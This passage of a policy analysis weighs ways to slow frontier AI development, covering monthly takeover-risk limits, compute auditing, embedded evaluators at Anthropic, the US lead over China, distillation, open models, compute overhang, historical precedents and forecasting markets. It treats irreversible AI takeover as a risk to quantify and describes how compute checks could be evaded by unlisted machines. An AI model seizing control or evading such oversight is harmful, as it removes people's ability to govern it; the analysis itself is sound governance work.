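In the project's example, an 18-month race to AI that outperforms top experts carries a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover. Regulation reduces this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China, and with three frontier companies that works out at roughly 1% per company per month. The arithmetic is correct. Over 18 months, the chance that at least one company causes a takeover is:

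*1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 42%*

But this assumes that the dangerous period still lasts 18 months. If regulation adds a year, three companies that each run a 1% risk a month create a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40% over 30 months, the average monthly risk per company would have to fall to about 0.57%. A monthly limit on its own therefore allows more total risk the longer development takes.

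A monthly limit on risk can also slow companies down without making anyone safer. Gan separates the danger of operating a powerful model, which grows with time, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how much stronger it is. A company could halve its monthly training risk by taking twice as long to make the same improvement. This would make the limit easier to meet, but the total training risk would be unchanged and the company's existing models would be in use for longer. Adding a limit on the risk from each new generation of models would reduce this problem.

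The estimates would be guesses about something that has never happened. The AI Futures Project notes that METR's existing risk report contains no numerical estimates of this kind. Two assessors might look at the same evidence and put the monthly risk at 0.9% and 1.1%, and a company could continue under the lower estimate but would have to stop under the higher one. With billions of dollars at stake, the company would have a strong incentive to argue for the lower estimate.

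Governments could also misuse the estimates. A hostile administration could favor assessors who gave high risk ratings to a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove bias. Suspicions about political motives in the Fable dispute make this a real concern. A compute cap is harder to abuse because it sets the same percentage for everyone and auditors can count chips. That gives a government that wants to slow development soon a strong reason to cap compute first and leave numerical risk limits until assessors have some record of accuracy.

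### How evaluators would check

To enforce most of these rules, evaluators would need to know how a company uses its chips. Larsen and Dean suggest that each company log every job, including who ran it, which model it used and how many chip-hours it took. The company would use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, and publish the totals after an independent auditor had checked them.

The auditor would have to look for false labels as well as missing chips. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even a waiting period needs this kind of accounting. An evaluator could search the logs for jobs that used the restricted model, but would also have to check that nobody was running it on unlisted machines. Without these checks, a company might use the public version of its model as an ordinary customer and bring the results back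 into the company.

The best test of outside access so far is METR's study of Anthropic. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny, and held around 15 interviews. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the study was separate from the company's later commitment to embedded evaluators.

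In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the speedup had exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. It is hard to call the public statement false, but it gave readers a more reassuring impression than Anthropic's own evidence supported.

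The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses the speed of research as a warning sign. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reading the November study, METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted by thezvi).

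Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed a lot. McCandlish accepts that the removals make the conclusions harder to check, but argues that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show competitors how to go faster.

That defense is reasonable, and it would be less of an obstacle to enforcing a rule. An evaluator would not have to describe the research to report that a company had used a restricted model on day 20 of a 60-day wait. But the evaluator would need the right to tell a regulator without the company's permission. METR could publish its overall conclusions and say that Anthropic had removed evidence, but it had no power to stop anything.

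Amodei wants embedded evaluators to work somewhat like bank supervisors, according to Diario TI, and Anthropic has begun working with METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. thezvi supports the arrangement but says evaluators still lack the full access the companies promised. METR's study took two or three people most of a season to examine one question at one company. Checking compliance would take far more people, because a permanent inspectorate would have to follow thousands of jobs at several companies while the research was happening.

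### Voluntary rules and the proposed law

Anthropic's 14-day wait gives everyone some practice with the idea, but it is far weaker than the rule Amodei wants Congress to pass. If a new model doubles the speed of research, the wait delays Anthropic's research by seven days per generation, while the proposed law would delay it by 30 to 45 days and would also cover Anthropic's closest rivals.

A compute cap is the most likely of these rules to slow development measurably, but it is the one Amodei rejects in his essay. A binding waiting period has more industry support and could slow development by a fifth if AI's contribution to research keeps growing. Either rule would probably require the current president to change position or a new president to take office.

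Reporting rules are likely to come sooner. Lifland proposes verified disclosures of computing power as a first step, partly because they would let a company prove to its rivals that it was holding back. Disclosures alone wouldn't slow research, but without them, a government that restricted internal research would have trouble checking whether companies complied.

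## Whether rivals, China and open models would undo a slowdown

American rules on internal research would bind companies in the United States but not their competitors in China, and voluntary restraint binds only the company that chooses it. A slowdown could therefore fail even if every restrained company kept its word. Another American company or a Chinese developer could take the lead, or the postponed progress could arrive all at once when the delay ended.

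A rival undoes a slowdown only if it passes the company that held back, because catching up alone doesn't advance the frontier.

### American rivals

Google kept releasing models while OpenAI paused training and Anthropic postponed it. Gemini 4 Carbon became generally available on November 10, as Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (2026), and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) also lists two more models, Neon and Hydrogen. Google was somewhat cautious with Carbon, delaying its general release for about two weeks. During that time it limited the model to selected cybersecurity specialists while it strengthened protections against misuse, according to KultureGeek's *Gemini 4 Carbon, l'IA la plus puissante de Google, est disponible*.

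KultureGeek reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beat GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on most benchmarks. In some rankings it trailed only Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released the day before, according to Monitorul de Galati's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon, cel mai puternic model AI al companiei*. The newspaper warns that Google published these results itself and that companies often choose tests that suit them. In late November, Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's independent index with 65 points, ahead of models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

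Frontier models kept improving during the autumn, and Anthropic contributed to that progress even as it postponed its next pretraining run. Any effect of the delay on public models should not appear until 2027.

The autumn does show how close Google is. If Anthropic were three months ahead of Google and added six weeks to every generation, it would lose its lead after about two generations. Google would then be ahead, and further delays at Anthropic wouldn't slow the frontier. A few careful companies can therefore delay the frontier only by roughly the length of their lead. A law covering every American developer would remove that limit, but it wouldn't apply to developers in China.

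### How far behind China is

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, according to the Epoch AI estimate that ChinaTalk uses. Other estimates vary considerably. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports an estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but cautions that the center probably has a political agenda.

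Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* describes an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The last estimate, reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, is from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Lag behind the frontier |
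|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models, on average | About 7 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading Chinese open-weight models in mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 for most of 2025) |
| US government | DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with GPT-5 | 8 months |
| Tveit Ihle, published tests | Chinese models before June 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Tveit Ihle, private tests | The same | 8 to 10 months |
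| Mozilla | Open-weight models up to September 1 | 4.4 months |

Tveit Ihle's two results are the most useful because they show that the gap nearly doubles when the test questions are secret. He thinks Chinese companies may be teaching to the test, possibly without meaning to. The shortest estimates of the gap are therefore probably too low. ChinaTalk also suggests adding about two months to Epoch's figure, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models internal for months.

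The gap has probably grown since the summer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model, scored 47 on the index, compared with 65 for Fable 5.2. The lag could reach nine months, according to Tom's Hardware.

These estimates all measure how long ago American companies reached the level that Chinese companies have now. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, which is how long Chinese companies will take to reach today's frontier. The forward-looking gap matters more for a slowdown, but it is harder to estimate because that requires guesses about future chips, talent and AI's help with research.

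### How China keeps up

Given how few chips they have, Chinese companies ought to be further behind. ChinaTalk explains the difference in three steps:

1. Chinese models are about seven months behind.
2. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates from past trends that this advantage alone should give a lead of about 13 months.
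3. The institute estimates that distillation, in which Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models, recovers about 6.5 of those months.

A sixteenfold difference in computing power is four doublings and is worth about 13 months, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Distillation recovers the equivalent of two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares it to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

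Distillation works well because it replaces expensive training with a cheaper kind. American companies now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods. A follower can instead ask the finished model questions and train on its answers. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a test in which DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

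The American companies say their models are being distilled on a huge scale. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee in April that Anthropic had found three Chinese companies using over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was reporting more than 180 million messages in five months. Moonshot denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation.

The 6.5-month figure is a rough estimate. ChinaTalk notes that the evidence behind it is scarce and that other estimates vary widely. The value of the chips is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in 2025 that a tenfold advantage in computing power was worth one to two years, whereas the institute's numbers imply about 11 months. Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, argued in testimony to Congress that there are limits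 to how much distillation can improve a model, and that Chinese companies have made real innovations of their own.

According to ChinaTalk, distillation is only part of what Chinese companies gain by following American ones. It prefers the word "drafting", from cyclists who ride close behind a leader to avoid the wind. Chinese companies can also buy older training data for a fraction of its original price, use methods that American companies have already shown to work, or steal secrets.

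Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways a company short of computing power can keep up with its rivals: innovate faster than they do, copy their innovations, or train on their models' outputs. Only faster innovation gives it a chance of overtaking them, though catching up can make it easier to overtake later.

ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to agree. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models, and Chinese media reported that he did so partly because copying Claude would make it hard to surpass. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House.

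### If American companies slowed down

The usual objection is that an American slowdown would give China the lead. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month counts. ChinaTalk tests this objection with two scenarios. In one, the government limits research inputs, such as computing power or the use of AI. In the other, companies keep developing models but hold finished ones back for longer.

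Limits on research would cost the United States a good part of its lead but probably not all of it, ChinaTalk concludes. One reason is that each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power, so giving up a large share costs relatively little time. The institute's figures give a rough idea of how little, using the limits proposed for internal research:

| Share of computing power left for American capability research | Remaining advantage over China | Lead without distillation | Lead if distillation recovers half |
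|---|---|---|---|
| 64%, as now | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 32% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 15% | 3.75 times | 6.2 months | 3.1 months |
| 5% | 1.25 times | 1 month | Half a month |

These numbers assume that Chinese companies don't change how they use their own chips. On that assumption, the United States could halve its research computing and stay well ahead, but the AI Futures Project's strictest minimums, which leave only 5% of that computing, would erase nearly all of the lead.

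The table also treats a limit as a single loss of ground. If a limit lowers the rate of progress for as long as it lasts, the lead keeps shrinking. Suppose that China would otherwise advance at the same pace as the United States. Then:

*months until China draws level = months China would need if American progress stopped ÷ fraction by which American progress slows*

If the United States halted, China would need more than seven months to close a seven-month gap, because it would soon run out of new American models to copy and its progress would slow. The AI Futures Project puts the lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up, which means Chinese companies would advance at between a third and two-thirds of their usual speed.

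| American slowdown | If China keeps its present pace | If China slows because it has less to copy |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth | 35 months | 60 months |
| One-half | 14 months | 24 months |
| Complete stop | 7 months | 12 months |

The forecast is that frontier AI development will slow by a fifth for at least a year. Even if China didn't slow at all, the American lead would shrink by only 2.4 months in the first year, and no Chinese model would reach the frontier for almost three years. Chinese competition therefore wouldn't directly undo a modest slowdown. The bigger danger is that American politicians will be frightened by the shrinking lead and drop the rules long before anyone overtakes the US.

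This arithmetic could be wrong in two ways. AI's help with research could make an unrestricted Chinese company much faster than it is today, and the lead would then disappear sooner. Or AI could speed up American companies more than Chinese ones, because the American companies have better models and far more chips to run them on. The lead could then keep growing even under restraint.

#### When companies hold models back

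In ChinaTalk's other scenario, American companies wait longer before they release a model. If learning from American models saves Chinese companies about six months, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The balance between the two countries might therefore hardly change.

The real gap could even widen, because the American companies would still have their unreleased models. There would be a limit, though, because a Chinese company with nothing to copy would still progress with its own chips and ideas. ChinaTalk estimates that such a company would be 13 to 14 months behind.

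Release delays are therefore the safest rule for a government that worries about China. They also do the least to slow frontier development, because research continues during the delay.

### Chips, copying and breathing room

Amodei accepts that democracies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down on their own. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes his argument that they should keep that lead as large as possible, "to give us the breathing room we need." He considers stricter controls on chips and distillation part of pacing. Anthropic makes a similar case in its policy writing, calling export controls "incredibly successful" and blaming loopholes and distillation for how close China has come. The company would gain commercially from weaker Chinese competition, but the evidence on chips mostly supports its case.

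The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because it and its allies block sales of the most advanced chipmaking machines and memory to China. Chinese companies make up some of the shortage with American chips they buy, smuggle or, most often, rent in data centers abroad. American chips will provide about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027.

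On November 19, the Commerce Department began requiring overseas data centers to get permission before renting large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). Some operators that already rent to these companies have until February 17, 2027 to get permission, and officials will decide case by case.

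The rule may already be slowing Chinese companies. Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but one source told Reuters that the restrictions could push it into 2027. A person familiar with Moonshot said that without any overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Both sources are anonymous, and companies have an interest in blaming the rule for their delays.

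American companies are also making distillation harder. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has, by its own early estimate, reduced the data that copiers collect by 90% to 99%, and may give up 5% to 7% of its revenue to do it. ChinaTalk doubts that the defenses will hold. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign accounts, and hiding a model's reasoning doesn't hide the code it writes or the tools it uses. Chinese companies seem to copy coding skills most, and coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

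Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, called the combined effect of the chip and distillation measures a "total lockdown" in the short term, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Their longer-term effect is less clear. Alibaba is training its next Qwen models on chips of its own design, and Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with Huawei. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by VOA, calls 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

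Hindustan Times compares Chinese companies to a water-skier behind a speedboat, who slows when the boat does. If the barriers stopped Chinese companies from copying American models, those companies would fall further behind, which would give the United States more time. But they would also no longer slow down when American companies did, so an American slowdown would use up the longer lead faster.

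Some people in Washington want the United States to widen its lead over China before slowing down, but none of those Qian asked could clearly say how large a lead would be enough. She thinks the worry about China is partly psychological, because people keep finding new Chinese advantages to fear. Many of these matter little at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. And of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

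Her argument exposes a weakness in Amodei's plan. If the US has to get ahead before it slows down, politicians can always say that it isn't far enough ahead. The export controls would then hold China back without ever leading to an American slowdown.

### Open models

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a government can't withdraw them once people have downloaded copies. Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* notes that roughly 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face are based on Chinese ones.

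Open models are unlikely to undo a slowdown by overtaking the frontier. Mozilla estimated in September that the length of task open models could handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But the newest closed models have since pulled ahead, and Mozilla relied on METR's tests, which are unreliable for the longest tasks.

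Not everyone can run the best open models. Mozilla's suggested setup for Kimi K3 uses 64 or more AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single chip was 23 points below the top of the Artificial Analysis index, so anyone without a data center is much more than 4.4 months behind.

Open models can undo the benefit of a release license. If the government blocks a model because it is too good at hacking, an open model with similar abilities may appear within a year. Anthropic had Mythos by February 2026, and Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie predicted in June that China would match it before the end of the year, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A license can give hospitals and software companies time to fix their systems, but it can't hold back these abilities for long.

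Open models could also weaken rules that make a company wait before using its new models for internal research. A 90-day wait should avoid this problem, because the company's previous model will usually be better than any open one. Under a nine-month wait, the best open model could be as good as any of its own models the company was still allowed to use.

### The overhang

Even without a rival, a pause might only postpone progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate, describes this problem, known as compute overhang. Chips keep getting better and cheaper while a company pauses, and when the pause ends, the company can use them all at once, so several small improvements become one large jump. Researchers would have less chance to find faults in a slightly stronger model before a much stronger one arrived.

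If developers can enlarge their biggest training runs fivefold each year, the first run after a six-month pause could be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the last one before it. At 15 ECI points a year, catching up completely would mean a jump of 7.5 points.

That jump could cancel the delay once the pause ends, but it wouldn't normally put the company ahead of its original schedule. An overhang is therefore stronger as a safety objection to pausing than as a reason to think a slowdown won't happen.

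A full catch-up is also less likely than it looked in 2023. The case for it depended on a pause slowing the discovery of better methods only slightly. Companies now find many of those methods through large experiments, increasingly with AI's help, so a rule that restricts both the experiments and the AI help leaves fewer discoveries to use when the pause ends. Companies also use their chips rather than stockpile them, and a company that serves customers with its chips during a pause can't move them all back to training without disappointing those customers.

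How a rule ends also matters. One long pause with a fixed end date builds up more unreleased progress than short waits in every generation, which let a little out each time. The AI Futures Project worries about "dry tinder", meaning computing power that could feed a very fast takeoff if restraint collapsed. It worries about this mostly under an international agreement that had lasted for years, and considers it less important for domestic rules.

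Some people in the 2023 debate preferred a "surgical pause", in which the leader waits until just before AI becomes dangerous and then stops for slightly less time than its lead. Pausing then would give researchers the most useful models to study. But the leader would have to know how close the danger was and how far behind its rivals were, and estimates of how far China lags still differ by a factor of two.

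### Beijing's answer and the case for an agreement

China's government has publicly rejected the American calls to slow down. After Amodei's September essay, it accused the companies of "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook," TechRadar reported. The state newspaper China Daily called his proposal a "self-serving bid for profit."

Another state outlet, Global Times, published *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, in which the telecom analyst Ma Jihua predicted that no company would really slow down, because "they all want others to slow down while they keep running." It is easy to read Amodei's essay this way, since he asked for both a slowdown and tighter controls on China.

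*America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), from China's Fudan University, describes distillation as widely accepted in the industry and criticizes American companies for now calling it theft.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says Beijing takes AI risk seriously and is planning a good deal of regulation, but won't accept that China's own progress is the problem. She thinks a major security incident could change its policy on open models. Judging by its response to COVID-19, she expects it would restrict access and keep the details to itself. China could therefore slow its own developers for its own reasons, making the forecast slowdown more likely even without an agreement, though there isn't yet much sign that it will.

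After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments arranged an AI dialogue that was due to begin in November. Schaefer expects it to be difficult because the two sides start from such different positions. A dialogue could help them warn each other about incidents, but it falls far short of a treaty that limits training.

The AI Futures Project thinks such a treaty is probably necessary. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

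The group still supports domestic rules in the meantime, because China might follow the American example and the rules would teach officials how to run an international system. Slowing down could also protect the American lead if companies used the time to secure their models against theft by a determined government.

The disagreement with Amodei is largely about how much time safety needs. Even if the United States slows down gradually, it can add a total delay only about as long as its lead, between seven months and a year, before China catches up. That is enough for a slowdown of a fifth that lasts two or three years. But if Lifland is right that safety research needs years, it is far too little without China's cooperation.

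## How likely the whole path is

A slowdown might never begin, even if China couldn't undo it. Companies would have to keep holding back, and governments would have to adopt rules that the United States has so far only debated. But people have held back from other promising technologies, and those cases help explain how restraint starts and what makes it last.

### Four technologies that slowed

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread antibiotic resistance or cancer. Scientists appear to have complied, although no law required it. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the moratorium with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.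 The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the work, made similar rules a condition of its grants in 1976. Congress debated bills that would have covered private companies too, but passed none.

The moratorium lasted seven months. By 1978 the young company Genentech and its partners had made human insulin in bacteria, so the technology as a whole lost little time. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* says Asilomar did much to keep the research from outpacing knowledge of its risks, but warns that commercial rivals rarely show the restraint that scientific rivals can. The scientists also had an informal agreement, and the forecast does not include one.

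Research on dangerous viruses followed a path more like the one in the forecast. Gain-of-function research alters a virus in ways that can make it more infectious or more deadly, usually to learn how a pandemic might start. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop some of this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for gain-of-function studies of flu, SARS and MERS, and asked privately funded researchers to stop voluntarily. The funding pause lasted until December 2017, when officials began to review risky proposals one by one.

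Voluntary restraint came first here, then accidents, then government control over the research itself. But the pause covered only a few projects, and the government could easily impose it because it funded them. Frontier AI developers don't depend on federal grants. Better evidence for the forecast came in May 2025, when President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. He opposes slowing AI but was willing to stop research of another kind.

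Nuclear power slowed far more. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut construction costs by a steady fraction, according to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*. Then tighter rules and public opposition reduced the number of plants, so builders had fewer chances to learn to make them cheaper and safer. AI Impacts says safety oversight raised the cost of building an American plant tenfold. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered in the second half of the 1970s. They didn't need an agreement, because each could see that its own project was no longer profitable. High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand than utilities had expected also contributed.

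Nuclear power is the best precedent for separate decisions and national rules slowing a technology for decades, but it would be hard to repeat with AI. This is because an AI developer can improve its models by using them internally, whereas engineers mostly improve reactors by building them. Partly for this reason, AI Impacts is very uncertain about how much limits on deployment would hold back the development of dangerous AI.

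European governments blocked new genetically modified crops for years without passing a ban. Companies already needed the European Union's permission to sell or grow them, and approvals stopped in October 1998. In June 1999, five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules for labeling and tracing the products. The next approval came in May 2004, ending what people called the "de facto moratorium". The EU then made its approval rules stricter, and since 2015 national governments have been able to ban even approved crops from their fields. Meanwhile, farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina planted modified crops on a huge scale.

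| Technology | Who held back | Was there an agreement? | Rules | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Scientists | Yes, an informal one | Conditions on federal grants | Seven months for most paused experiments |
| US nuclear power, from the 1970s | Utilities | No | Licensing, which already existed and became stricter | Very few new plants for decades |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | The US government, as funder | No, though researchers had agreed to an earlier pause | Review of risky proposals | Three years for a small field |
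| Modified crops in Europe, 1998–2004 | National governments | Five declared a common position | Stricter approval, labeling and national bans | Over five years without approvals, but little effect elsewhere |

None of the four cases followed the order in the forecast. Licensing for reactors and modified crops existed before anyone held back, and controls on DNA and virus research didn't depend on a license for finished products. The companies with the most to gain didn't start the restraint in any of these cases.

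The European case also suggests that a license can become a much bigger obstacle than lawmakers intended. The approval system was meant to let safe crops through, but once enough governments refused to use it, it blocked every crop. An American AI license could work the same way under a president who wanted a slowdown.

### Restraint that failed

Boeing hurried to produce the 737 Max after its rival Airbus announced a more efficient airliner. According to Homeland Security News Wire, the pressure to catch up led Boeing to hide the plane's limitations. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people, and American regulators then grounded the Max for 20 months.

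Boeing needed certification for the 737 MAX from the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency on which Anthropic modeled its licensing proposal. But the agency had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees, so certification didn't slow the company enough to find the fault or keep its race with Airbus from affecting safety. It did give the government an effective way to ground the plane after two crashes. A frontier AI license might do roughly the same if developers' own staff supplied most of the evidence.

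Even a treaty can fail. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons program. AI Impacts considers that program the best example of people secretly pursuing a technology widely seen as unethical. Unreleased AI models are also easy to hide from anyone without access to the company's computers.

### Why these cases don't give a base rate

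Four successes and two failures don't show that restraint works two-thirds of the time. Calculating the base rate would require a list of every technology that faced serious calls for restraint, including the many cases where nothing happened and historians had little to write about. Four successes in eight attempts would make the rate 50%, and four in 100 would make it 4%.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated and 11 more that it considers plausible, including modified crops in some countries. Because AI Impacts chose cases where restraint held, the collection can help explain how restraint works but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

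AI companies may also hold back less than people did in these cases, because they have more money to make. AI Impacts' biggest doubt about its examples is that it isn't clear who would have made money from the technologies. Geoengineering, for instance, might be worth trillions of dollars a year to the world by limiting climate change, but no company could collect most of that. AI developers already bring in tens of billions of dollars by selling their models. AI Impacts also notes that inspectors can recognize a nuclear plant early in its construction, while a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

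One of its other cases supports the forecast. Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine, might have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but researchers didn't run one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. AI Impacts explains this by saying that people blame regulators for approving something harmful but rarely for refusing something useful. An AI licensing authority might therefore grant licenses more slowly than pressure from companies would suggest. That would happen only if the public could trace harm to a particular approval, which is easier with a drug than with software that criminals have misused.

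### What forecasters expect

Several groups have published forecasts about parts of the path. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions, while Manifold is a market where people bet with play money. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction. The exact wording matters:

- **A pause by a company.** Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) covered a halt to all training runs above a certain size, for safety reasons, before 2026. Manifold's *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs* specifies that a pause of any length would count.
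- **A license.** Metaculus' *Will the US or California require licenses to train large AI models* (2023) had a deadline at the end of 2025. Manifold's *Will the US require a license to develop frontier AI models* has a deadline of 2028.
- **A federal requirement.** Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* concerns 2026. According to Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*, the measure must impose at least one new safety duty, such as testing or incident reports, that depends on a model's general capability.
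- **Vetting the most dangerous models.** Manifold's *Will the US enact AI regulation for all Mythos+ models in 2026?* (2026) requires a statute or final federal rule covering models about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Voluntary reviews and export orders don't count.
- **A blocked release.** The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

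| Event and deadline | Chance | Forecasters | Date of forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% | 85 | June 2025 | Metaculus |
| License to train large models, US or California, before 2026 | 0.1% | 47 | November 2025 | Metaculus |
| License to develop frontier models, US, by 2028 | 44% | 22 | April 2026 | Manifold |
| New federal safety requirement in 2026 | 21% | 820 | July 2026 | Metaculus |
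| Binding federal rule for Mythos-class models in 2026 | 35% | 7 | June 2026 | Manifold |
| US, UK or EU restricts a first release by 2030 | 50% | Expert panel | May–June 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |

The 2.5% forecast of a pause was reasonable for 2025, because no company paused in time. It would have been a poor guide to 2026, when OpenAI halted its frontier training in September. That halt would probably have counted as a pause if it had happened nine months earlier. Forecasts about rare events can go out of date this quickly when the technology starts causing incidents.

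The market prices for licensing deserve much less trust. In October 2024, Metaculus put the chance of a license before 2026 at 10%, and that forecast fell almost to zero as the deadline approached. The 44% figure for 2028 comes from only 22 people betting play money. On the question about Mythos-class models, one automated trader estimated 15% to 18% instead of 35%, because an agency would have needed to publish a draft rule by June to finalize it by December.

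Some small markets are inconsistent. Manifold's *When will a national law be in force in the US* covers laws that could in principle stop a model from being trained or deployed. In mid-December 2025 its four traders put the chance of such a law at 69% before 2029 but 66% before 2030, though the second probability can't be lower than the first. They also gave a 34% chance that one would be in force within about two weeks.

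Broader definitions don't always produce higher forecasts. Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?* reported a 32% chance in March on Kalshi, a real-money market. Even a law that only kept chatbots from dealing with customers could have counted. Polymarket, also a real-money market, has similarly loose rules, but ClearMarket's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?* recorded a price of only 9% there in June, after about $99,000 of trading. Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?* reported that Polymarket's version for the previous year ended without a qualifying law. None of the main frontier bills had passed by early December 2026, so Polymarket's traders look more accurate.

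A longer-range forecast is more useful for the licensing stage. In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) showed a 35% chance that the federal government would mandate safety checks for AI models before January 20, 2029, when Trump's term ends. Safety checks are a weaker requirement than a license. But the forecast predates the Hugging Face attack, the export controls and the midterms, all of which probably raised the chance.

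The Forecasting Research Institute's result is the best of these results for the forecast, although its 50% estimate covers three governments and any restriction on a first release. The median expert gave a 25% chance of such a restriction by 2028 and 75% by 2034. The US government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after the survey closed, but this didn't count because Anthropic had already released them.

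The panel may also underestimate how fast AI will advance. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts expected the best model to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. An early version of Mythos reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. If experts underestimate how quickly AI becomes dangerous, they may also underestimate how soon governments will react.

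### What nobody seems to have forecast

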